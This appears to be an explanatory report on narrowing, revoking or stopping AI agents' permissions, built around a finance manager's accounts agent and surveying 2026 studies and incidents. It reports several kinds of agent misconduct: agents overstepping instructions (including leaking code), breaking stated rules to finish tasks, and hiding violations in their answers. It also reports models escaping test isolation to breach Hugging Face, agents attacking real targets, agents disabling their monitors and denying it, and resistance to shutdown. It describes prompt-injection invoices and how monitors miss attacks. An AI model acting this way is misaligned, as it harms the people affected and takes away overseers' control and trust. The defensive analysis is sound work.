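Many services lack basic checks. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. More than 40% offered tools without checking who was calling. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. The study predates the July revision of the specification, but the revision has no effect on a server until its operator adopts it.

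### What agent frameworks leave to the developer

If the identity system and the outside services can't narrow the agent's access, the developer can still narrow it in the harness. Dantuluri and Sundi examined how much help developers get with this from MCP and three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The standard in their analysis, dated 31 August 2026, is that an agent must not be able to exceed the permissions it was given, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

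The paper derives eight requirements from this standard. For example, each delegation may only narrow access, a revocation must promptly reach the components that enforce it, and those components must make their decisions without relying on the model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default. MCP met some, most of those only partly, and had no mechanism for narrowing access when one agent delegates to another.

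The paper's evidence is strongest for LangGraph, where a scripted agent made forbidden calls in a test and they succeeded. The findings for CrewAI and AutoGen come from reading the code that runs tools, and those for MCP come from reading the specification. The MCP results are also less certain than they look, because one of the paper's tables gives MCP partial credit for revocation and another gives it none. Either score is defensible, since the specification leaves the authorization server to each deployment.

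Developers can still restrict agents built with the frameworks, none of which is presented as an authorisation system. They can add a forwarder or a payment gateway, and those who work in JavaScript could also build on Endo, the capability system that Miller works on. But a company that installs a framework and changes nothing has no switch for the finance manager to use. In a separate audit, Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

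Dantuluri and Sundi also argue that no existing standard combines everything a chain of agents needs, including narrower permissions at each step, short lifetimes and tokens tied to their holders. Niyikiza tries to combine much of this in a draft they don't discuss, but the draft is still an individual submission.

### Have these controls contained a misbehaving agent?

Neither EconoTimes nor Digital Matters reports a test in which Microsoft's graded responses contained an agent. Bradley looked at the menus and settings of one preview, and Silverlock's nightly task is a worked example, not an experiment. Vendors describe what they intend their products to do, but a buyer also needs to know how often the risk score misses a bad payment, how many good payments it blocks and how many calls succeed before the restriction takes effect.

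Dantuluri and Sundi tested a demonstration program of about 160 lines that checks every tool call. It blocked all 11 of their attacks on its design, including an attempt to use a token derived from a revoked one, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, but the program they tested is separate from that product.

In another test, they simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with an ordinary broad token, but an average of 1.5 with their program. This difference follows from the design, since the program allows only the actions in the sub-agent's task and the simulated tasks were tiny. The test provides little evidence about a sub-agent whose task legitimately includes payments.

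The speed measurements are more informative. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, so slowing the agent down is a weak reason for a company to leave out a local check.

These tests used no language model, and the program was not connected to any of the frameworks. The best measurements of how models respond to narrowed permissions still come from research prototypes such as PORTICO and DelegateGuard, which their own designers tested on small sets of tasks.

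According to Dantuluri and Sundi, VotalAI's commercial product also relies on the customer's existing identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra, to revoke access. A customer would therefore still need to test how soon an agent's calls start to fail after someone revokes its access through that provider.

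## What happens when agents go beyond or around their permissions?

Suppose the finance manager now has a working payment gateway that limits the accounts agent to payments of up to 200 dollars each to six known suppliers, and she can switch its payments off. The agent can still cause harm in four ways, and narrowing its permissions helps much more with some than with others.

| Failure | What the accounts agent might do | What narrowing or revoking achieves |
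|---|---|---|
| Overstepping | Delete old ledger entries when the manager asked only for a list | Prevents it, unless the task needs the same permission |
| Confused deputy | Pay a stranger's false invoice, or get the sub-agent to pay one | Limits what the misled program can do |
| Forbidden combination | Read suppliers' bank details, then email them to an outsider | Prevents it if the agent never has both permissions, or if the system tracks its earlier steps |
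| Broken enforcement | Get past the payment gateway | Little, if the change relies on the broken control |

A single event can involve more than one of these. An agent that obeys an instruction planted in an email oversteps what its user asked for and also acts as a confused deputy for whoever wrote the email.

### Overstepping an instruction

An agent oversteps when it has a permission but uses it outside the scope of its instructions. In AuthorizationBench, the test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, agents did this in 19.2% of runs. In one task, a user asks why a program won't compile and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent publishes sensitive code there from the user's account, then reports the correct fix.

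The test left the forbidden actions possible, so the 19.2% measures how often agents did something that an enforced limit could have blocked, not how often they defeat such limits. An agent with permission to read the forum but not post could still have found the fix, and the code would have stayed private.

To find out what leads agents to overstep, the researchers compared 87 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair included a malicious instruction. The other included only ordinary pressure from the user's wording or from the task's files, messages and events. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure, and all four models overstepped more often under ordinary pressure. A company that only screens its agent's mail for attacks would therefore miss many cases of overstepping.

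The agents were not much more careful when the stakes were higher. In another 91 pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They also took a forbidden action in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, so a finished task doesn't show that an agent stayed within its permissions.

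These figures probably miss some overstepping, because the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed for each task. The tasks were also short, so the figures are weak evidence of how agents behave when they work for days.

The finance manager can most easily prevent overstepping when the forbidden action needs a permission that the task doesn't. The read-only wrapper described earlier, for example, stops the agent from deleting ledger entries. Prevention is harder when the right and wrong actions use the same permission, such as paying a real invoice once and paying it twice. She then needs limits on the details of each call, or a person to approve it.

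### Does it help to state the limits?

A simpler option is to tell the agent more clearly what it may not do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), using agents that write and change software. They prepared two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running a model called GLM-4.6, overstepped in 0.0% of scenarios with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. With two other models, removing the paragraph raised the rate from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%.

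The effect is probably smaller in general. The researchers picked these scenarios by hand and call the result an upper bound. In their full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, files and distractions, the difference for Claude Code with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. One rate from the small set was also unstable, at 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another.

The harness mattered more. OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, although Qu and colleagues excluded its timed-out runs. This is better evidence for approval steps than AuthorizationBench provides, because here the harness determined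 how readily the agent asked.

Stated limits seem to work less well when the agent can't finish its job within them. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) includes 30 security-testing tasks in which the agent was asked for a secret code it could get only by breaking its stated rules. The right response was to try what the rules allowed and then give up. Eight models broke the rules in 558 of the 1,440 runs that stated them, or about 39%. The best model stayed within the rules in 86.7% of its runs and the worst in 34.4%.

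The best-behaved model was also one of the two weakest, solving only 12.2% of the tasks when it had no rules to follow. It may have broken fewer rules partly because it rarely got far enough to break them. But more capable models don't always behave worse. Without rules, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81.1% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71.1%, yet Opus stayed within the rules in 70.0% of runs, compared with 34.4% for Sonnet.

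Caldwell and colleagues regard these violation rates as an upper bound for work that an agent can finish legitimately. The tasks also resembled a hacking contest, so the models may have detected that they were being tested. A language model identified 331 of the violations from the run records, and it tended to report too many. An expert confirmed violations in 36 of 50 runs it had flagged and found none in 50 runs it had cleared.

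Rewriting the rules as a formal document made no consistent difference, and the researchers advise against relying on wording instead of technical containment. Checking only an agent's answers isn't enough either. In 46 runs, the agent broke the rules and obtained the code but didn't hand it in, so its final answer looked like that of an agent that had obeyed.

An overseer can also accidentally leave an agent with no permitted way to finish its task. If the manager revokes the payment permission but leaves in place the instruction to pay every invoice by Friday, the agent can finish only by finding another way to pay. When she narrows its permissions, she should also change its instructions and tell it that "I could not pay these" is an acceptable result.

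### Why an AI model's approval differs from a fixed rule

Coding agents make so many requests that users get tired of approving them. Several products therefore offer an automatic mode in which a second language model, the permission checker, approves or refuses actions for the user. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the checkers in three such products on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files.

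| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Legitimate actions refused | Out-of-scope actions approved once the request stated the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20% to 26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

With the original requests, the checkers in Codex and Qwen Code refused a larger share of legitimate actions than of out-of-scope ones. None of the three checkers distinguished between the two kinds of action to a statistically significant degree.

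The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier tool calls. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets but didn't say that colleagues' files were off limits. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved the action, as a person who didn't know the rule might have.

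Stating the rules also reduced wrongful refusals to 2% or 3%. When the agents restarted the tasks with the rules in their instructions, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. This result is much better than ScopeBench's, probably because the agents could finish these tasks without breaking any rules. The rules were also unusually good because the researchers took them from the test's answer key, while a company's own list would have gaps.

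Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rules. When Yang and colleagues gave the same actions to a more capable checker from each vendor, wrong approvals rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. They fell for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict on many actions, which Claude Code treats as a refusal. Claude Code also blocked many more legitimate actions.

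Even with complete rules, one difference that matters to an overseer is that a model's judgement is less consistent than a fixed rule. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. A program that compares a file's owner with the user's name gives the same answer every time.

A model may also weigh a rule against other considerations. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, yet approved 16 of them, nearly always with a reason such as limited or reversible damage. A fixed rule would block the accounts agent from paying even 50 dollars to a supplier outside the approved six. An attacker might also be able to persuade a checker that reads text, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

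Fixed rules also have weaknesses. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a rule about ownership can't be applied until something looks up the owner. The checkers also did worse when they lacked context. In a common test of nine models, they approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they had the rules but not the earlier tool results, and 4% when they had both. Some limits, such as "delete only what nobody needs any more", are also hard to write as rules.

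As with policies that a model writes, the fixed rules should set the outer limit, within which the model can only refuse more.

### Confused deputies in agent frameworks

When the accounts agent pays a stranger's false invoice, it may be following its instructions exactly, since its job is to pay invoices. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for protection against this in the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools the model can use. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", which is unrelated to capabilities in the sense of unforgeable references. None of them checks by default whether the company allows the particular values in a call. The software may confirm that an account number has the right format, but not that the company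 has any reason to pay that account.

To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed request of the kind a misled model might make, which redirected a merchant's income to an attacker's account. LangChain's default settings carried it out in a simulated payment system. A separate program called ScopeGate refused the same request. ScopeGate requires every call to pass four checks:

1. The tool is on the operator's list.
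2. Restricted values, such as the payee's account, are on an approved list.
3. Any amount of money is a valid number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, trusted software has supplied a key that helps prevent the same payment from going out twice.

ScopeGate refuses the call if a check fails or crashes. It is essentially the `payer` object described earlier, placed in front of all the agent's tools.

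ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls by an attacking model that had 40 attempts and could read the reasons for earlier refusals. It wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls, though ten is too few to show how much real work it would disrupt. Fixed checks can also have bugs, and the prepared attacks revealed that an earlier version of ScopeGate accepted an invalid amount.

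Such checks may matter most for routine work, which companies often give to cheaper models. In a related test by Mellafe Zuvic, 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorised call in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. All the attacks came from one person's collection, so other attacks could produce quite different rates.

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of ScopeGate's policy may come from a model, even indirectly. If the accounts agent could add suppliers to the approved list, a false invoice could lead it to add the fraudster and then pay them. The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation, which, taken literally, would prevent the manager from lowering the limit at noon. But the danger is that the agent might influence the change, and the separate `control` object described earlier should prevent that.

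Approved lists don't catch every bad payment. If one of the six suppliers sent an inflated invoice for 190 dollars, ScopeGate would allow the payment. Revoking the payment permission would stop it, but would also stop all legitimate payments.

The accounts agent can also keep making payments after losing its permission by having the sub-agent make them on its behalf. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) proposes that every request carry a record of who delegated it. The gateway could then trace the payment to the accounts agent and refuse it.

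That works if the sub-agent's software attaches the record. But if the accounts agent uses an ordinary message to persuade the sub-agent to start a new request, the record may begin with the sub-agent. The manager should therefore still revoke the permission for both.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

The accounts agent has good reasons to read suppliers' bank details and to send email. If it reads the details and then sends an email, it may leak them, although neither step breaks a rule. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that ordinary access control cannot prevent this, because it checks each action without regard to earlier ones. They propose policies that take into account the whole sequence of steps the agent has taken so far.

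Each policy is a function with four inputs:

```
p = policy(agent, steps so far, proposed step, shared record)
```

The result *p* is the probability that the proposed step would break the policy. Access control is a special case that usually depends only on the agent and the type of step, and returns either 0 or 1. An instruction in the agent's prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it can't block a step.

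A separate component calculates *p* for every policy before the step takes effect, and combines the results:

```
v = 1 - (1 - p1)(1 - p2)...(1 - pn)
```

Suppose the company rates suppliers' bank details 8 out of 10 for sensitivity. One of the paper's example policies scores each attempt to send data outside the company by dividing the highest rating the agent has encountered by 10. An email to an outsider scores 0 if the agent has read nothing sensitive, and 8/10 = 0.8 after it has read the bank details. If a second policy scores the same email 0.5, the combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9. The company decides which scores lead to a request for approval and which end the task.

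These numbers are less precise than they look. A sensitivity rating of 8 out of 10 isn't a measured probability, and Kaptein and colleagues list calibration as an open problem. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so it counts a danger twice when two policies respond to it.

The policies must be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce any decision. An auditor couldn't do this with the permission checkers that Yang and colleagues tested. For most policies, the system can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole history at each step.

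Revocation can have a similar effect. Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet revokes an agent's permission to make outside contact before the agent receives protected data, so the agent can't carry out the second half of the combination. A path policy leaves the permission in place and is checked at each call, so it can still allow an email that a person has approved. Both work only if somebody has identified the dangerous combination beforehand.

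A combination can also be spread across several agents. If the accounts agent reads the bank details and the sub-agent sends the email, neither agent's own history contains both steps. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial firm that must keep its advisers' information from its traders and has one agent working on each side. So their shared record covers all the organisation's agents. If the agents can save notes, the record also has to last longer than a single task.

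A path policy can easily be too strict. The accounts agent has to read bank details to pay anyone, and it may then need to email a supplier about a missing invoice. A policy that blocks all outside email after the first payment would stop that ordinary work. The company could instead allow email only to addresses already in its supplier records. Kaptein and colleagues present a framework without experiments, so their paper doesn't measure how much useful work such policies would prevent.

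### When the enforcement itself fails

Path policies, approved lists and narrow permissions all depend on complete mediation, meaning that every action the agent takes is checked. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent able to write its own code might bypass checks that run inside the agent's program. They place their checks outside that program, but still assume that the agent stays within the environment the checks cover. The confinement theorems rest on much the same assumption, and Santos-Grueiro's tests of PORTICO excluded agents that bypass the monitor.

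*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during security tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The failure was in enforcement, since the models were already not supposed to have internet access, and a stricter policy behind the same controls would not have helped. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and is building more isolated test environments with tighter limits on internet access.

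An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was mainly a case of overstepping. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security test in the same month in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and none escaped the test environment. Bhushan draws the same contrast, calling AISI's case an authority failure and OpenAI's a containment failure.

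Nine of the ten runs involved one model, Claude Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs in total, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The conditions were unusual because AISI had also switched off safeguards that ordinary users can't remove. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope, a situation much like the dead ends in ScopeBench. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain what happened.

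The limits in AISI's test were partly unstated, since nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way. Later experiments suggest that telling them might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

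Narrower network access would have helped here, since the agents used access that AISI had given them. AISI is now adding finer network controls to these tests, and its staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. In a follow-up post, AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

An overseer also has to know what access an agent actually has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had given them one. This is another reason for the finance manager to test what the gateway refuses instead of relying on a list of the accounts agent's permissions.

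Revocation is much less dependable after enforcement has failed. If the accounts agent oversteps but its payments still go through the gateway, the manager can switch them off there. Once the agent has got past the gateway, that switch may do nothing, and she can no longer rely on the 200-dollar limit to cap its spending. She would have to act somewhere the agent hasn't reached, for example by asking the bank to block the company's account. That would also stop payroll, but she could no longer count on a more selective control.

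## When is it better to narrow an agent's permissions than to stop it?

The finance manager can choose between narrowing the accounts agent's access and stopping it, because the payment gateway still works and she doesn't know why the agent made the odd payments. If the agent had got past the gateway, she would have to stop it.

### Reasons to narrow first

Stopping an agent can cause a second incident if other work depends on it. NHI Mgmt Group, which specialises in the accounts and credentials that software uses, relays this argument from Cerbos, a company that sells authorisation software. An agent that moves money or updates official records may be halfway through a job when someone shuts it down. Staff then have to work out what it had finished and do the rest by hand. The interruption may also break a regulation.

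NHI Mgmt Group therefore prefers a "dimmer switch", with settings such as read-only access, access to a few tools, or no access. It advises companies to decide in advance which work can survive a full shutdown, and to practise changing an agent's permissions during a task. The argument is plausible, but it comes without figures on how often shutdowns cause harm, and Cerbos has a product to sell.

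Narrowing an agent's permissions can also be better than stopping it when the evidence of a problem is weak. Three round payments to unknown payees could be fraud, or they could be payments to new suppliers that charge round sums. A manager whose only option is to stop the agent may wait until she is more certain, while the payments continue. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that one anomaly doesn't prove a failure, since an agent may have good reasons to change a decision. He argues that a lower spending limit or an approval step can be used instead of a shutdown.

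Letting an agent keep running can also help its operators learn what is wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. By watching the model do real work, OpenAI found failures that its tests had missed, and it built new tests from them. But OpenAI paused access to the model while it fixed the problems, so this case is better evidence for starting with narrow access than for leaving a misbehaving agent running.

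Observation can also be unreliable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in October two agents switched off or removed monitoring during internal coding jobs, and one of them denied it. OpenAI hasn't determined whether they were trying to evade monitoring or following instructions too eagerly. Even a monitor that stays on can miss many attacks. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

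If the manager keeps the accounts agent running in order to watch it, she should get her information from the payment gateway and the bank, whose records the agent can't change.

### Reasons to stop first

An overseer who narrows an agent's permissions has to guess which ones matter, and early in an incident that guess may be badly wrong. The best-documented example comes from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026:

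- On 27 June, an alert led responders to unexpected agent activity inside OpenAI's research network. On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the evaluation.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day they had a rebuilt version running with tighter limits.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.
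- On 8 July, agents got past the new limits. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
- On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running at all.

Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI hadn't shut down the evaluation and paused training when it discovered that its agents were communicating in a way nobody had planned. OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant this communication was. The limits they added on 5 and 6 July dealt with only the part of the problem they understood.

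The timeline doesn't clearly show that OpenAI should have stopped the evaluations instead of narrowing permissions. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, so they had evidently been paused already, and a stop would have prevented the breach only if it had lasted until OpenAI understood the cause. OpenAI also describes no restrictions between 27 June and 5 July. If staff had seen an easy option short of a full stop on 27 June, they might have used it.

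A second reason to stop an agent is that it can misuse any permissions it keeps. OpenAI found with its long-running model that steps that each look acceptable can add up to a result nobody would have approved.

Narrowing can also delay a stop that turns out to be necessary. Once the odd payments cease, the problem looks solved, and staff may put off the investigation to work on the month-end close. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that limits this kind of delay. It expects responders to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The manager could similarly set a deadline when she narrows the agent's access, and stop the agent if nobody has explained the payments by noon the next day.

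Stopping isn't always quick or complete either. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training environment and kept running for two and a half hours. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but on 29 July they had to shut down another version they had missed.

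Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different kinds of work in mind. OpenAI's rule covers research and evaluations, which a company can usually rerun later with little loss. Cerbos is considering hospitals and payment systems, where people need the work done right away.

### Working out the cost

An invented example shows how these considerations trade off. Let *p* be the chance that the accounts agent is seriously misaligned, meaning that it is pursuing something other than what the company wants. If it is, the company expects to lose 2,000,000 dollars with the agent's full access in place, 500,000 dollars if the manager narrows it, and nothing if she stops it. Narrowing also costs 8,000 dollars in lost work, and stopping costs 40,000. The expected costs are:

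```
leave alone:  2,000,000 × p
narrow:       8,000 + 500,000 × p
stop:         40,000
```

Narrowing is cheaper than leaving the agent alone when 1,500,000 × *p* exceeds 8,000, which means *p* is above about 0.5%. Stopping is cheaper than narrowing when 500,000 × *p* exceeds 32,000, which means *p* is above 6.4%.

| Chance of serious misalignment | Leave alone | Narrow | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
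| 0.2% | $4,000 | $9,000 | $40,000 | Leave alone |
| 1% | $20,000 | $13,000 | $40,000 | Narrow |
| 4% | $80,000 | $28,000 | $40,000 | Narrow |
| 10% | $200,000 | $58,000 | $40,000 | Stop |

If the manager couldn't narrow the agent's access, she should stop it once *p* passed 2%, where leaving it alone would cost as much as stopping it, 40,000 dollars. Between 0.5% and 2%, the option to narrow improves safety, because she uses it on an agent she would otherwise have left alone and cuts the expected harm by three quarters. Between 2% and 6.4%, the option reduces safety, because she keeps running an agent she would otherwise have stopped. At 4%, for example, she accepts 20,000 dollars of expected harm to save 32,000 dollars of work.

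That trade is good for the company on average, but it may not be acceptable to everyone. If the harm would be a leak of suppliers' bank details, the company saves money by putting its suppliers at risk. The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is, and a small company might not survive losing 500,000 dollars.

The manager only has to judge whether the chance *p* is clearly above or below about one in sixteen, so it doesn't matter that nobody can measure it to within a percentage point.

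### If narrowing works less well than expected

The 500,000-dollar figure is the weakest part of the calculation. If the harm that remains after narrowing is *h*, then narrowing is the cheapest option for values of *p* between these two limits:

```
lower limit:  8,000 / (2,000,000 - h)
upper limit:  32,000 / h
```

As *h* rises, the limits move towards each other.

| Harm that remains after narrowing | Narrowing is cheapest when *p* is between |
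|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0.5% and 6.4% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.8% and 3.2% |
| $1,500,000 | 1.6% and 2.1% |
| $1,600,000 or more | Never |

Suppose the manager puts *p* at 5%. She expects narrowing to cost $33,000, so she chooses it over stopping the agent, which would cost $40,000. If the remaining harm is actually $1,000,000, the expected cost of narrowing is $58,000, and she should have stopped the agent.

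She is more likely to underestimate *h* than overestimate it. She may not know about a permission the sub-agent holds, or a service that is slow to apply the revocation. She will probably also base her estimate on how the agent behaves when nothing is wrong, but a seriously misaligned agent may look for gaps that an ordinary one never finds.

An incomplete stop, by contrast, strengthens the case for narrowing. If payments the agent has already scheduled would still cost the company 100,000 dollars after a stop, narrowing stays cheaper until *p* reaches 8%.

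The prospect of an investigation makes little difference to this choice. Suppose the costs build up evenly over the three days, and an investigator will know what went wrong after one day. For that day, narrowing costs about 2,700 dollars plus 167,000 × *p*, and stopping costs about 13,300. The two costs are equal when *p* is 6.4%, the same as before. Keeping the agent running to learn more is worth extra risk only if it would reveal something that the agent's logs and a test on a copy of the ledger would not.

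### What should trigger a cut

Three recent designs deal with how a system could narrow an agent's permissions automatically. Each answers a different part of the question.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) specifies Narrow as one of six operations that a system can use besides allowing or refusing an agent's next step. The others are Pause, Escalate, Modify, Defer and Rollback. One part of the system, the reasoning plane, decides how to respond to the step, and four other planes carry out the decision. Those four cover the network, identities, the machines that agents run on, and data. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system records what the agent did.

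Narrow removes some of the agent's permissions and lets it continue from the same point:

```
before:  {read mail, read ledger, post entries, pay}
remove:  {pay}
after:   {read mail, read ledger, post entries}
```

Once an agent's permissions are narrowed, all later checks use the smaller set. The operations can also be combined. If the accounts agent plans an unusually large payment, the system can use Escalate to send the plan to the finance manager. She can reply with Narrow, and the agent carries on without permission to pay. An action goes ahead only if every part of the system that must enforce the decision confirms that it has done so.

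Tallam argues for the design's main safety properties but doesn't formally prove them. He tested the core of the decision software, not a complete system with a live agent.

The Narrow operation still needs a rule for when to use it. Shajari proposes that an agent should have only as much access as current evidence justifies. Even genuine evidence can stop applying when conditions change. If a company has tested a trading agent only in calm markets, for example, the results don't justify letting it trade freely in a crash. The agent's owner sets a ceiling on its permissions, and the system lowers them below that ceiling when the evidence for them no longer applies.

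In Shajari's main test, the owner's ceiling was 30,000 dollars per order, and in normal conditions the agent could place live orders of up to 10,000 dollars on its own. When the simulated market entered an unfamiliar state, the agent could only propose practice orders of up to 1,000 dollars, which needed a person's approval. Its earlier permissions returned when the market went back to normal. In a separate test, the system refused an order that it had authorised before the agent's permissions were narrowed but had not yet carried out.

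The same approach could respond to an agent's behaviour, for example if a monitor notices that the agent has started following instructions in text it retrieved from an untrusted source. Shajari suggests only recording a single minor anomaly, cutting permissions if it recurs or a second source confirms it, and acting at once on credible evidence of something severe. But he didn't test any response to behaviour, which is the part the finance manager needs most. Behaviour is also harder to classify than a market change that the researcher controls.

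Evidence alone doesn't determine how much to restrict an agent either. Somebody also has to choose how cautious the policy should be. When Shajari gave two policies identical evidence about the market, one withdrew live trading altogether and the other allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, consider how far a cut should spread when agents delegate work to each other. They put each branch of delegated work in one of three modes, called normal, restricted and jail. An agent may do only what all of the following allow:

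```
permitted now = permissions delegated to the agent
                ∩ what the branch's mode allows
                ∩ what current policy allows
```

Suppose the sub-agent reads a malicious invoice and an outside monitor reports it. The system could put that branch in jail mode, where the sub-agent can read approved diagnostic material but can't change records, send anything out or delegate further. It would also reassess the accounts agent's work on that branch, in case the malicious text has spread. Unrelated branches would continue as before.

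The system refuses a request if the information needed to decide on it is missing or out of date. This is safer than assuming nothing is wrong, but a monitor that goes offline can halt legitimate work. Khan and Syed illustrate their rules with worked cases and report no experiments. Jail mode only refuses requests, so a company that wants to isolate the agent's program needs a separate sandbox.

For the accounts agent, sensible triggers follow from the cost example. One odd payment raises *p* a little, which could justify requiring approval for new payees. Several odd payments could justify removing payment permissions from both the accounts agent and its sub-agent. An attempt to switch off a monitor or get past the gateway should trigger a stop, because it raises *p* and suggests that narrowing will work less well than the manager assumed.

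### Who may restore access

None of the three designs lets the agent make these decisions itself. In Shajari's design, an agent can ask for more access, but it can't decide whether the evidence is good enough or raise the limit on its own permissions. The evidence should come from sources the agent doesn't control, such as protected logs, hidden tests and human reviewers. Khan and Syed's design allows permissions to be restored after the situation improves, but never beyond what someone originally delegated, and it doesn't guarantee that they will be restored automatically. As with saved copies in Agent libOS, Rollback in Tallam's design shouldn't restore permissions that Narrow has removed.

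Restoring permissions automatically makes sense when they were cut for a reason outside the agent. In Shajari's test, the original concern ended when trading conditions returned to normal. Good behaviour from an agent with reduced permissions is much weaker evidence that restoring them is safe. If the accounts agent behaves well for a week without being able to pay anyone, the manager has learned little about what it would do if its bank connection were restored.

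A better test is to recreate the situation that went wrong. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. These caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. The finance manager could do the same with the original invoices, in a simulated set-up like the one described earlier.

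The person who approves the restoration also matters. OpenAI's new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may then let the model continue if the alarm seems false. This is convenient, but the user usually wants the work finished and may dismiss the alarm too quickly. For serious incidents, OpenAI plans to specify who can approve restoration. In the accounts department, that could be someone who isn't responsible for closing the books on time.

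Stopping an agent can also be a step towards narrowing its permissions. TechSpot reports that OpenAI paused research in which its models could run code or use the internet, then resumed some of it under tighter controls. Much of the work involving its Astra model stayed suspended until it met new requirements, including reduced privileges and simulated attacks. The finance manager could likewise stop the accounts agent for an afternoon, find out which permissions it and its sub-agent really have, and restart it with only the ones she has checked.

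### Do models resist losing permissions?

In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. No published experiment seems to have tested whether they also resist when an overseer removes only some of their permissions.

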